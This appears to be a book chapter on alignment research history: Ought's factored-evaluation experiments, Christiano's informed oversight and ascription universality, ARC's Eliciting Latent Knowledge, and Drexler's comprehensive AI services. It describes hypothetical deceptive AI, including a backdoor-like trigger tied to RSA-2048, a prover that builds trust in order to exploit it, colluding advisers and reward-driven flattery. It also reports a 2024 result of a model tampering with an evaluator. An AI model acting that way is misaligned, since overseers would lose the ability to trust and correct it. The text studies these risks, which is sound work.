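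By October 2019 more than 60 participants were together working over 150 hours a week on the new experiments. A typical question was what a critic for the music magazine Pitchfork thought of an album. Two experts read the whole review and each proposed an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to make a wrong answer sound right. The judge chose between the two answers but could read no more than 650 characters, which was never enough for the whole review. The experts could say anything they liked, but their quotations had to be accurate.

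The judge could ask the experts up to six questions. Both experts answered each one, and a different judge, who could also ask up to six questions, decided which answer was honest. If every judge used all six, a tree with three levels of questions below the top would need 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 judges. Trees also became unmanageable in practice. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments among 22 people, and never produced an answer. Ought responded with a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agreed to argue about one path through the tree and conceded the rest. Debate had kept its arguments short in much the same way.

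Ought had expected players to discover good strategies by trying to win, but most of the strategies they found worked only for these rules and for music reviews. Christiano and Ought's William Saunders suggested that the judge always ask the experts how to decide between the answers, and then follow that procedure. This moves the difficulty to another question, which the dishonest expert can also answer. Ought concluded that a few people would have to work on strategies full-time. It also decided to give each subtask to several people and combine their answers, because even skilled participants sometimes misread a question. By October, Ought had not shown that factored evaluation worked reliably on these texts.

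### Forty-nine film reviews

Ought then simplified the experiment by removing the questions and the live opponent (Ought 2020). An Ought employee read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, such as that a film takes a progressive view of relations between men and women. The employee then argued for the claim, whether it was true or false, using quotations from the review. A second expert chose other quotations to rebut the argument.

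Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be sound. This is the main difference from debate, where the judge normally reads the whole exchange. Some judges saw a smaller claim and the quotations meant to support it. Others saw the smaller claims and estimated how likely the main claim was if all of them were true. At least four people judged each step, for a total of 2,722 judgments.

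For each step, Ought took a chosen percentile of the judgments and compared it with a threshold. If any step fell below the threshold, the whole claim counted as false. For example, if four people rate a step at 40, 60, 70 and 90 per cent, the 25th percentile is 55, so the step passes a threshold of 50 but fails one of 60.

The table shows the best results for each depth of argument when Ought chose the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80 per cent of accepted claims true. The counts cover 51 reviews at depths 0 and 1, and 49 at depth 2.

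| Depth | What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | The claim with quotations for and against it | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | One step of an argument made of smaller claims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

A judge who called every claim false would have been right 51 per cent of the time. Judges who saw only the claim were included to test whether it could be judged without the arguments, and they could not do better than chance. The arguments therefore helped, but the results do not show that the extra level did. With about 50 claims, accuracy varies by some 7 points either way by chance alone, and depths 1 and 2 differed by only 4 points. Some judges at depth 2 could also read up to 600 characters, while those at depth 1 could read only 400, which gave depth 2 an advantage.

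Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, and the results depend heavily on them. The best setting for depth 2 was the 1st percentile with a threshold of 23, so a single judge who rated any step below about 23 per cent could cause a claim to be rejected. Accuracy was 59 per cent with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50, and 55 per cent with the median and a threshold of 75. The best setting also depends on how many people judge each step, which Ought did not control. An extra judge can lower the lowest rating but never raise it, so more judges mean more rejected claims, whether or not the claims are true.

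The results are so sensitive because the judges disagreed widely. For many steps, some judges thought the claim very likely and others very unlikely, given the same evidence. The judges were also too trusting, and on average rated most steps above 50 per cent even when the claim was false.

Judges made some errors because they couldn't see the whole review. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. The quotations called them "kids" and "brats", which fitted the claim, although the critic meant immature people in their twenties. Other parts of the review made this clear, for instance by mentioning that one was a college graduate, but the rebuttal could quote only 200 characters, and the evidence was spread across a review of perhaps 5,000. Of the nine false claims that passed with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50, eight passed partly because judges didn't notice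 that some necessary evidence was missing, and a quotation can't show that a review doesn't say something.

True claims failed for a similar reason. One review praised a film by describing a long series of small humiliations that its heroine suffers. The praise is clear only from the paragraph as a whole, not from any single sentence. Ought hoped that larger trees and rebuttals written as claims instead of quotations would solve such cases, but it hadn't tested either.

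The experiment was also easy in ways that Ought acknowledged. Ought's staff wrote the claims, knew the experiment's purpose, and had instructions to choose claims that a depth-2 argument would support well. Results might have been worse for claims that needed more inference from the text.

### Can a model divide the questions?

In the long run Ought wanted models to do all the work, including dividing the questions. In 2019 it fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released that year, to do this for a set of test questions called Complex Web Questions. One of the questions was which of the schools that the physicist Ernest Rutherford attended was founded most recently. The system split each question, searched Google for the answer to each part and combined the results. It answered about 30 per cent of the questions correctly.

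Ought also collected questions about quantities, such as the number of cells in a very small species of frog, which a person might estimate by dividing the frog's volume by the volume of one cell. The model chose the same steps as a person only 15 per cent of the time, even after Ought had put the examples into a strict format. Ought called these results weak initial evidence that training language models to divide questions might be promising. The 30 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how well the same model would have done answering the questions directly.

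Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and went on to build tools with language models. Evans announced the last results on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). Wei Dai later asked there whether these were the final results, since they didn't seem conclusive and he could find no further experiments, but nobody replied.

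### Wentworth's objection

In August 2022 Wentworth argued that the whole approach had been a mistake and that Ought's results were predictable, though he called his post a rant and said his considered view was kinder. His main evidence was that companies and government offices have divided mental work among people for centuries, with strong incentives to do it well, and often do it badly even when most of the people mean well. For example, a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve can work with a lawyer who knows how to write one, but Wentworth expected an owner who was also an expert in contracts to write a much better one alone.

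Wentworth accepted that people can divide some problems, and gave assembly lines and competitive markets as examples. But anyone who wants to align AI this way has to divide nearly every problem and its parts, and a single part that can't be divided can block the rest. Another researcher described the same difficulty from experience in engineering. In their view, ten people can design a better device than one, but only because they explain things to each other until they all understand most of the device, and a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail.

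Wei Dai replied that economists trace most of the waste in organisations to their members' conflicting interests, which copies of one person lack. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups where about 20 people shared a goal and coordination was still hard. He thought prices, for example, are useful mainly because people learn from them how much things are worth, which they need to know even when they want the same thing.

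Shah gave two more reasons why a tree of AI copies might do better. The first was that teaching an elaborate procedure to everyone in a human organisation takes more work as the staff grows, whereas designers need to teach copies of one model only once. The second was the size of the tree. After 100 rounds of amplification in which each agent can ask two subquestions, the system approximates a tree of 2^100 agents, or about 10^30. Wentworth accepted the first reason and wanted testing it to be a priority. He rejected the second because organisations usually get worse as they grow, and because one can defend almost any plan by saying that things might change at an enormous scale.

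According to the argument from size, failure in a tree with 42 subquestions can't show that a tree with 10^30 agents would fail. One commentator on Ought's results did not expect a small group of people to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook that none of them had read, and doubted that Ought expected it either. Ought had planned from early on to make trees larger by reusing stored work and automating parts of the work. It also chose tasks where success would support a case for safety, not tasks where failure would refute factored cognition.

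That is correct, but it also means that a success with 42 subquestions would have been little evidence that the larger tree would work. The causes of failure are more informative than the number of failures. Some of them, such as the bug that 41 players missed and the judges who misread a question, are ordinary mistakes that more checking could catch. The film reviews were a different problem because the evidence lay in the whole text and no short extract contained it. More workers with the same limited view of the text would not help unless someone found a better way to divide the reading. Dai warned of this problem with the example of the radiologist, and Ought's experiments are the best evidence from human participants that it is common even in short, easy texts.

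### What the limits cost

Ought's workers operated under several of Armstrong's safeguards at once, so these were the first experiments on how much such limits reduce capability. A judge evaluating a claim about a film gave *answers only*, had no access to the review (*confinement*), and saw one step of one argument (*reset*). Only one number in the judge's answer, from 0 to 100, affected the result. It carries less than 7 bits, which makes it a strict form of *narrow output*.

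The rule that let through just one false claim also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones, and dividing a reading test made it take at least six times as long. Relay players worked under looser limits and could write as much as they liked, but later players then spent their ten minutes reading the notes. These results come from people with little practice, and long notes would be less of a problem for a model that reads ten pages in a second.

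*Reset* was also the hardest limit to impose on people, because they can't forget what they have seen. Ought had too few participants to give every step of an argument to someone new, so it asked participants whether they had already learned something relevant and discarded the judgments of those who had.

Ought's experiments resembled Armstrong's comparison of separate oracles, since several people judged the same step separately before combining their views. Armstrong had expected honest oracles to agree. Ought's judges had no reason to lie but still disagreed widely, so disagreement between oracles might mean only that the question is hard.

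The experiments did not use *counterfactual scoring*, because the experts wrote for people who would read their arguments. The experiments also did not use *random checking*, because the judges examined every step. Ought hoped that judges with no knowledge of a subject would one day be able to trust a long expert argument after checking a few of its steps.

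## Ascription universality, 2019

Ought's judges rated false claims too highly when the evidence lay in parts of a review that they couldn't read. An overseer training a capable AI agent has a similar problem, except that the missing evidence may be inside the agent. To judge an action, the overseer must be able to find out what the agent knows about it. Christiano named this problem informed oversight in March 2016, a month after he proposed ALBA.

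### One book in a million

Suppose a developer wants an agent to write original stories, and an overseer scores each one. The agent was trained on a million books, and it copies an obscure one and changes the names. To detect this, the overseer would have to compare the story with all million books, which would take almost two years at a minute each. A smarter overseer would hardly be faster. If the agent named the book, the overseer could confirm the copying in a minute.

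Wei Dai did not see at first why plagiarism mattered for safety. Christiano's more worrying example was an agent that defends a computer system and earns a high reward whenever no attack appears to succeed. If the agent recognises a break-in that looks harmless to its overseer, it earns the same reward for ignoring the break-in as for stopping it. The overseer can read every log the agent reads and still miss the break-in, because training may give the agent a skill that nobody has written down.

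Mild versions of this have already happened. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposed making up for rare detection with large penalties. The overseer could compare each story with one book chosen at random. This would catch a copied story once in a million times, so copying would not be worthwhile if the penalty were more than a million times the gain. The scheme needs a set of clues, here the list of books, that always includes one that would expose the agent. It also needs an agent that understands how the penalties work, because one that learned only from its scores could copy 100,000 stories and still have a 90 per cent chance of never being penalized.

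### What a program knows

Christiano's fuller answer was to require an overseer that knows everything the agent knows. This is hard to define, because a program has no readable list of its beliefs. In January 2019, he offered a four-part definition, which he called preliminary, in *Towards formalizing universality*.

The overseer is a question-answering system, A, and its beliefs are the answers it gives. If someone asks A whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two) and A answers "probably", then A believes there probably are.

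*The other program's beliefs are whatever a reasonable interpreter would ascribe to it.* Christiano calls this program C, for computation. C might be silent or misleading, so asking it is not enough. An interpreter could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer its beliefs about the position from its moves. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 had that number not been prime, an interpreter could say that the program knows the number is prime. Christiano required A to match the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to C, rather than picking one correct method.

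*A has to be better informed than C.* It would be natural to require A's estimate of every quantity to be more accurate than C's, but no system can achieve that. Even true information makes some estimates worse. If Ann's car is missing from her drive, a neighbour will reasonably think she is out, though the car may be at the garage and Ann at home. Christiano therefore defined the comparison from an observer's point of view. Let 𝔼 stand for the observer's expectations, 𝔼ᴬ for A's and 𝔼ᶜ for those ascribed to C. Then A dominates C if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitable fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

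𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼ᴬ, 𝔼ᶜ)] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴬ[X] | Φ(𝔼ᴬ, 𝔼ᶜ)]

The left side is the observer's estimate of X after learning Φ, and the right side is what the observer then expects A's estimate to be. Suppose A gives a bridge a 10 per cent chance of collapse and C gives it 60 per cent. If A dominates C, an observer who learns both estimates will also put the chance at 10 per cent. Φ must be simple to state, and an observer must be able to confirm it from finitely many approximate estimates. These conditions are meant to avoid paradoxes when X is about what A or C believes.

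*A gets resources in proportion to C.* No fixed system can dominate every program, because there is always a more sophisticated program. Christiano therefore used a family of systems, A[C]. In the idealised case, A[C] depends only on C's complexity, but in the practical case it can also examine C, for instance through debaters that share a neural network's internal values throughout its training. He hoped A[C] would need only a fixed multiple of C's budget.

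The family A[·] is *ascription universal* if, for every computation C, A[C] dominates every reasonable ascription of beliefs to C. This means that the overseer A[C] knows everything anyone could reasonably say C knows, and that someone who heard both the overseer's beliefs and those ascribed to C would side with the overseer.

This is a statement about an observer's expectations, so it does not guarantee that C will fail to trick A. C might act on an assumption that A considers silly but that turns out to be true. Christiano thought it was enough that nobody would have a reason to expect the trick to work, because the argument that AI is dangerous depends on such reasons.

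### Repairing the induction

Universality would repair the weakest step in ALBA's safety argument, the one from overseer to agent. In the earlier example, overseer B4 missed a loss hidden in agent A5's transfer of a company's money. An observer who knew what both systems believed would trust A5's figures, so B4 does not dominate A5.

Now suppose B4 does dominate A5. Let U(a) be the true value of action *a* to the company, and let B4 reward each action with its own estimate of that value. If training works, A5 chooses *a* over *b* only when

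𝔼ᴮ[U(a)] > 𝔼ᴮ[U(b)]

where 𝔼ᴮ stands for B4's expectations. By the definition, an observer who learns this also expects *a* to be worth more than *b*. The observer would still expect it after learning everything that A5 believes, because B4 has already taken that into account. So a transfer with a hidden loss gets a low reward.

This argument covers only actions that resemble those in training. Christiano considered an agent that behaves perfectly in training but turns on its users when it learns that somebody has factored RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. Nobody could say during training that the agent already knows it will do this, so an overseer who knew everything the agent knows might notice nothing. Christiano wanted a second system to search for situations in which the agent would misbehave. This system could describe a situation ("somebody has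 factored this number") without producing the factors.

He also wanted to use universality on HCH itself, since Yudkowsky had warned that a tree of well-meaning people might end up running a dangerous program that none of them understood. In this scheme, the tree examines the record of its own work. One part looks for the best argument that something in the record is dangerous, and another decides whether the argument is convincing. The check runs three times and the majority decides, but as with Christiano's other votes, the repetition doesn't help if every check has the same blind spot. *Universality and the "Filter"* (2021) refined the definition of universality to explain this method.

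### Ramanujan's street

Alex Zhu, who organised workshops on AI safety, proposed a hard test in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, early in 2019. Srinivasa Ramanujan was an Indian mathematician who recorded nearly 3,900 results, almost all of which have since been proved correct. In one story, he was given a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The task was to find *n* and a house *x* such that the numbers to the left of *x* add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction, an endless chain of fractions within fractions, which solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then "the answer came to my mind".

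Zhu imagined an AI theorem-prover that, like Ramanujan, reasoned by insights it couldn't explain. A tree of people who explain each step in words could check its theorems, as later mathematicians checked Ramanujan's. But an ascription universal tree has to know everything the prover knows, and Zhu saw no reason why explicit steps should reproduce the prover's insights.

One reply to *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* disputed the history. The two totals are equal when *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which is the same as

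(2*n* + 1)² − 8*x*² = 1

This is a form of Pell's equation, which mathematicians solve with continued fractions, and an experienced one could recognise it within a minute. The house is number 204 on a street of 288. Ramanujan's famous remark about the number 1729 also seems to rest on work he had done years earlier. Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in the early notebooks, was convinced that Ramanujan had reasoned his way to every one. So Ramanujan may be a poor example, but the objection does not depend on him, because a trained program can work in useful ways that resemble nobody's reasoning.

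Christiano replied that a universal overseer may rely on a prover's intuition "because it works". The overseer can check the prover's past claims against proofs, find that they were true, and trust the next one. It needs to know more only if the intuition depends on other facts that no record of past claims would reveal. The dangerous case is a prover that states true theorems to earn trust and plans to exploit that trust later. The overseer would have to know about this plan, even though the prover's record would be perfect.

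Dai objected that the record might support two explanations equally well: that the prover is always truthful, or that it is truthful only when people can check. He argued that this doubt would be too great for a scheme that relied on such judgments repeatedly. Christiano answered that the second explanation is probably catastrophic only if the prover is also working to subvert the system. That narrows the danger but doesn't remove it, because such a prover would take care to tell the truth whenever people could check.

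Dai also questioned how much computation the overseer would need. If the overseer gets ten times the prover's budget, it can take ten million steps when the prover takes a million. Working out why an opaque program succeeds might take far more, and might require new mathematics. If the number of steps grew with the square of the program's length, for example, the overseer would need a trillion. Another reader suggested that the overseer could reject any computation it couldn't understand within its budget. This would be safe, but it might rule out most useful programs.

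Dai concluded more generally that if the overseer has to understand everything a model does, then training the model amounts to programming it by hand in small nudges, and would probably be less competitive than ordinary training. Christiano replied that the overseer only needs to know what the model knows. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably knows nothing that its user doesn't, yet running it is much easier than choosing the line by hand.

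### Who decides what is reasonable

All of this depends on the word "reasonable", which Christiano never defined precisely. He described it through examples, adding that the interpreter shouldn't do the "hard work" for the program. A program that answers "yes" to everything will answer "yes" when asked if Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be unreasonable to say that it knows this. Most cases are less clear. Suppose a program predicts events in a room by simulating every atom, and Alice is in the room. If the program counts as knowing that Alice is angry, the overseer has to find the rule that connects atoms to anger. Christiano could only hope that finding this rule would not be much harder than finding the simulation.

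Armstrong saw a more basic problem. He had argued that nobody can work out an imperfectly rational agent's preferences from its behaviour alone, even by favouring simple explanations. He expected the same to be true of beliefs, so that an interpreter would be choosing what a program believes rather than discovering it. Christiano replied that far-fetched interpretations do no harm. Anyone can say that an adding machine has opinions about religion, but an overseer can easily dominate those opinions because the machine's computation does nothing to make them accurate. This reply deals with foolish interpretations, but it doesn't settle which of the sensible ones an overseer must match, and a developer would need to know that before testing a real system.

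Evan Hubinger's *Nuances with ascription universality* describes a case in which looking inside the program isn't enough. He imagined a table that lists every answer a deceptive system would give. The table's answers are just as deceptive as the system's, but it does no thinking, so an interpreter might find no hidden beliefs in it. Distillation could produce something similar. The remedy is to also count the beliefs of whatever produced the system, but the overseer then has to understand the whole training process as well as the finished model.

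The choice of observer is another difficulty. A debate judged by Alice can't be universal for Christiano unless Alice knows everything he knows. Any design that limits what each worker sees, as Ought's did, therefore fails the definition for an unrestricted observer, because it loses abilities such as the radiologist's skill with whole scans. Christiano considered judging such designs from a similarly limited point of view. He thought people should be fairly happy to learn that they would trust an AI if they knew no chemistry, even though it might cause a disaster that any chemist would have foreseen. He expected a better definition to make the limited point of view unnecessary.

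### The diamond and the camera

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which Christiano wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. It replaces the general question about all computations with the practical question of how to train a model to report what it already knows.

In the report's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and the owner watches through a camera. The system includes a model that predicts what the camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The model correctly predicts an image of a diamond, and the owner sees nothing wrong, but something inside the model presumably represents the theft. ARC wanted to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the model's internal state.

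People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Two different reporters would get all of those cases right. One translates what the model knows, and the other predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. They disagree only when the camera doesn't show the truth, as with the picture in front of the lens, and nobody can supply the right answer for training in those cases.

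ARC tested ideas by having one researcher propose a training method and another describe a situation where it would fail. In early 2022 it offered prizes for proposals and paid for dozens of partial ideas, but each failed on at least one counterexample. ARC then tried to explain mathematically why a model produces a given output, hoping to notice when a familiar output, such as an image of the diamond, had an unfamiliar cause.

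In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked inside a language model for a signal that behaves as truth should, giving a statement and its opposite probabilities that add up to 1. Answers based on this signal were, on average, slightly more accurate than those the model gave when asked. A Google DeepMind team showed in 2023 that many other signals pass the same test. When the researchers added an irrelevant word to half of the prompts, the method often found a signal for whether the word was present instead of one for truth.

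As of 2026 the problem is still open. Probes of a model's internal state can recover facts the model doesn't state, at least when researchers know what to look for and can check the results. Nobody has shown how to guarantee that a reporter will translate the model's knowledge in cases that no person can check. The need for a solution is more practical now than in 2019. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues showed a language model altering a file to make an automated evaluator treat a checklist as complete.

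### An overseer inside the box

Universality changes random checking more than it changes any other safeguard. Christiano's overseer can still examine a random sample, but it has to know everything relevant that the system knows about each case. If that were possible, checks would also work on answers beyond human ability, which Armstrong's checks could not cover.

*Comparison of separate oracles* no longer serves a purpose, because Christiano's overseer may share the system's weights and the observer always sides with the overseer when the two disagree. *Confinement* also can't extend to the overseer, because the overseer has to see inside the system.

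*Narrow output* is replaced by a limit on input. Christiano expected complex inputs to make the people in a tree behave badly, so he wanted to limit what each person could read, without limiting what the system could produce. The definition allows the system under examination to act in the world and remember what it has done, so it doesn't require *answers only* or *reset*. There is no *counterfactual scoring*, because the overseer reads the actions it scores, and the only protection against manipulation is that the overseer would recognise it.

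## Comprehensive AI services, 2019

Christiano's overseer had to know everything that a highly capable agent knew. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, doubted that anyone needed to build such an agent. Between 2016 and 2018, as a colleague of Bostrom's at the Future of Humanity Institute, he wrote a series of shared documents, largely in reply to colleagues who pictured advanced AI as one powerful mind. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) combined them into a long report.

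Drexler proposed thinking about AI services instead. A service delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. One service might translate contracts, another design aircraft wings, and a third check the designs for faults. Some would develop new services, so the collection could learn to do any task, although no single system in it could. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. He chose "comprehensive" over "general" because people took "artificial general intelligence" to mean an agent.

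### Tools, agents and money

The dispute dated from 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked why advanced AI had to be an agent. Google Maps works out a good route and displays it, but it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought a far more powerful program could also work as a tool, showing people its calculations and leaving the decisions to them.

Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is safe because people know what makes a route good and can tell whether they got one, but that they can't check a plan for rebuilding an economy in the same way. He thought that building a tool able to pick out the consequences its users cared about would involve many of the same problems as building a safe agent.

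In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen added an economic argument. A tool has to wait for a person, so a firm that lets its AI system trade shares or run a data centre directly will beat one whose system only gives advice. Branwen also argued that agents would be better at thinking. A system that can choose which data to learn from, which calculation to run next and when to stop will learn faster than one that can't. Even people who prefer tools would therefore end up building agents.

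Drexler avoided part of this argument by not requiring services to be tools. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk he gave before the report came out, Drexler (2018) said that many useful services are agents, such as a self-driving car, which plans and makes decisions. He objected only to the idea of a single system, "The AI", with an open-ended goal and the ability to rewrite itself. He didn't think anyone could say how to train it. He doubted that one reward could cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis-playing robots, or that these should be called one task.

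### Learning and competence

Drexler thought people expected a single agent because they used "intelligence" for two different things. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because he can solve hard problems. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new memories, he could still solve those problems. The two abilities come together in people, but software developers routinely separate them. They train a program, release a fixed version and train the next version elsewhere.

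Self-driving cars show the advantage of this separation. If 100,000 cars send their experience to one development centre, the centre gains experience 100,000 times as fast as one car could, and the cost of training is split among all of them. Engineers can also test new software before any car uses it. If each car instead rewrote its own software after every journey, it would learn more slowly, and engineers could not test the changes before the car used them.

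Drexler's favourite example of superintelligence without agency was translation. Translating a chemistry textbook or a novel well requires knowing chemistry, history and a great deal about human motives. A system that did this could have more knowledge than any person and still only translate one text after another, without having any plans.

### Automating research one task at a time

The usual story of an intelligence explosion, which goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s, has a machine designing a better machine, which designs a better one still. Drexler accepted that AI could improve AI very quickly, but he argued that this didn't require a machine that improves itself:

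1. If advances in AI can automate any human task bit by bit, they can automate the tasks that make up AI research.
2. Those tasks include designing training methods, building tests, searching for better network designs and designing chips. They are only loosely connected, and none of them requires a system that can do everything.
3. As each task becomes faster, the whole process speeds up, including the work of automating the next task.

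The technology improves, as it does in any research community, without any particular system having to change itself. By 2017, researchers had used AI to find network designs, training algorithms and hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model learns. A senior person at DeepMind told Drexler that choosing hyperparameters would always need human judgment, and Drexler asked whether his colleague took AI seriously. DeepMind then published a method that chose hyperparameters better than people did. Humans still had to define what the programs searched through, and Drexler expected this to continue for some time.

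Drexler also answered the worry that competition would push people out of the research process. He argued that people slow research down when they take part in it, but that they can guide it by setting goals and judging results, or monitor it for signs of danger, without holding up each step. He thought basic research needed little human involvement because a better training algorithm doesn't affect the world until somebody uses it to build an application. Applications do affect the world, but people's wishes are part of their specification.

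This distinction is weaker than it looks. An automated research process that runs its own experiments needs computers, software and often network access, so it already acts on the world. Any fault in its products would also spread to every application built on them.

### A request for a safer insulin pump

Suppose a hospital uses AI-controlled pumps that give insulin to diabetic patients, and a few patients have had dangerously low blood sugar at night. The hospital asks for a safer pump controller. Following the services and design process in Drexler's report, the request might go through these steps:

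1. A conversational service asks what went wrong and what the hospital would give up for more safety. A separate model, trained to predict what people approve of, warns that patients will object to an alarm that wakes them every hour.
2. Another service turns the conversation into a specification. It might say that the pump must stop if it predicts low blood sugar within the hour, and must not sound more than one false alarm a week.
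3. A design service generates candidate controllers, often from parts that already exist, such as a tested program for predicting blood sugar. It simulates each candidate on past patients' records and scores it.
4. Competing services propose their own designs, and critics look for patients whom each design would harm.
5. Doctors choose between the surviving designs. One prevents more night-time lows but leaves average blood sugar higher, while another does the opposite.
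6. The hospital installs the new controllers, and a monitoring service collects reports from all of them. A development service uses the reports to build the next version, which goes through the same tests.

No system at any stage has both the goal of making patients healthy and the power to do whatever it predicts will achieve that. Drexler made the same point about cancer research. Other writers had worried that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. He replied that medical research consists of many separate jobs, from modelling cells to allocating money, and that regulators and patients already oversee them, so nobody would have to define human welfare for a single machine.

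### Bounded tasks

Drexler argued that stronger optimisation makes a system less dangerous when its task is bounded, though people who worry about superintelligence often assume the opposite. Engineers who optimise a racing car remove everything that doesn't make it faster, so it can't carry forty passengers. Similarly, if developers penalise an AI system for every extra calculation, it will lose abilities its task doesn't need. The parts of an efficient development process, he wrote, would "have no spare time to daydream about world domination". They would also have no reason to acquire money or prevent their own shutdown, because neither would help them finish the task.

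The argument depends on what developers penalize. An insulin controller that loses points for computing time but not for harming patients may harm patients while using little computing time. A deadline limits how long a system works, but not necessarily what it does in that time. A trading service told to make as much money as possible in one day could still do a lot of damage. Drexler warned about unrestricted money-making systems and acknowledged that a whole economy of services would tend to accumulate resources and technology even if no single service sought them.

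The racing car comparison has also held up poorly. Removing seats makes a car lighter, but removing a language model's knowledge of chemistry has not proved the cheapest way to get a good translator. It is usually cheaper to train one general model and use it for everything.

### Separate components

In a system made of separate parts, developers can test each part and control what information it receives. A component can't pass on information it never received, even if nobody understands its internal workings. Developers can also monitor which services call on which. Drexler's example was a system that organises food production. Such a system would normally use services for cooking and delivery, but a request to a service that synthesises nerve poisons should set off an alarm. He called this a kind of mind reading, because it shows what a system is working on without anyone interpreting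 its calculations.

AI services that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. For example, a pricing service that raises prices when demand rises and a buying service that stocks up when prices rise may each pass every test but together cause a shortage. Drexler accepted that connected services might start to behave like an agent that nobody had designed, and called for more research on when this happens. He expected developers to notice and avoid such arrangements, which is plausible if problems appear early and on a small scale.

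Drexler also considered what to do if the most capable system available were opaque and untrustworthy. Developers could have several such systems compete to write the shortest program that can learn a wide range of tasks, from translation to chemistry. A program that short would have no room for geography, biology or knowledge of people, so it would lack the knowledge to plan anything harmful. Developers would then train it on data they chose. The idea is ingenious, but language models became general in the opposite way, by training on an enormous amount of text about the human world.

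### Reviewers who compete

Drexler suggested that people who cannot trust a single superintelligent adviser could ask many and have them criticise one another. This resembles Armstrong's comparison of separate oracles. The usual objection was that the advisers would collude against their users, and Drexler replied with a list of conditions under which collusion could be avoided.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
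|---|---|
| Only a few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector can ruin it |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | They have different histories and opposing aims |
| They deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others do | Each decides once, and most actions are hidden |
| They all know that this is their situation | They don't share that knowledge |

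Drexler thought good engineering would produce the conditions on the right anyway. He expected developers who want good answers to use several different systems to propose them and different critics to attack them. They would also tend to use fixed copies with no memory of earlier cases. He quoted Christiano's remark that the case for robust collusion relied on many unstated assumptions.

As with Christiano's votes, the diversity of the critics matters more than their number. If ten critics each have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a deceptive proposal, all ten will miss it less than 3 per cent of the time when they are independent, but 70 per cent when they are identical copies. A proposal may also have a flaw that even honest critics can't find. Conditions that depend on hidden actions last only as long as the systems can't communicate.

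### Decisions that people keep

Drexler expected people to keep setting the goals, partly because powerful people like to stay powerful. People will hand over tactical decisions such as those in missile defence, where a system has to react faster than any human. Strategic decisions can be made more slowly, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer a general several excellent options, with different balances of military effect, civilian deaths and international opinion.

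The adviser might still push the general towards one of them. Suppose a plan is worth 10 to the client if she follows it. She has a 50 per cent chance of accepting a plain description and a 90 per cent chance of accepting a flattering one. An adviser rewarded for results expects

0.5 × 10 = 5 for the plain description

0.9 × 10 = 9 for the flattering one

so it learns to flatter. Drexler proposed rewarding it for the result *given that* the client accepts. The reward is then 10 for either description, and the adviser gains nothing by influencing her choice.

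This works if the adviser's reward comes from a good estimate of what the plan would do, but less well if it comes from the clients who followed the advice. An adviser could then raise its average reward by wording a plan so that clients in difficult circumstances turn it down. It might also recommend plans that leave the client easier to please afterwards.

Drexler saw market competition as a bigger threat. If developers compete for users, the systems that succeed may be those that tell people what they want to hear, just as false stories often attract more readers than true ones. He gave the example of XiaoIce, a chatbot whose designers trained it to form supportive emotional relationships and prolong conversations as much as possible. Even when people set the goals, they can choose badly, and he thought human misuse would become a more serious problem than machines pursuing goals of their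 own.

### Would services lose to agents?

The report drew several replies in 2019. Rohin Shah, who summarised it for other alignment researchers, and the researcher Richard Ngo took the services picture seriously but thought integrated agents might eventually outperform it. One good reason to think so is that each time one service hands work to another, it has to put what it knows into a form the other can use, and something may get lost. Ought's relay players spent their ten minutes reading the previous players' notes, which shows how much time handoffs can take. An agent that keeps the whole problem in view doesn't need these handoffs.

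Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, found the report's main idea so sensible that he was embarrassed not to have thought of it. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, he wrote, but people built the car, the crane and the gun separately. He also raised three doubts:

- Some tasks have few past examples to learn from, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. People handle them with common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. Drexler agreed that such tasks might need a system with broad knowledge that learns as it goes, but thought it could still be a service.
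- Agents may be easier to train than services. If developers get general reasoning by letting systems compete in simulated worlds, the process will resemble evolution, and it may produce drives like those evolution gave people.
- Choosing may be part of thinking. People decide where to look, which books to read and which part of a problem to tackle first. AI systems had so far done without this, but Alexander wondered whether those that had it would eventually win. This is close to Branwen's argument.

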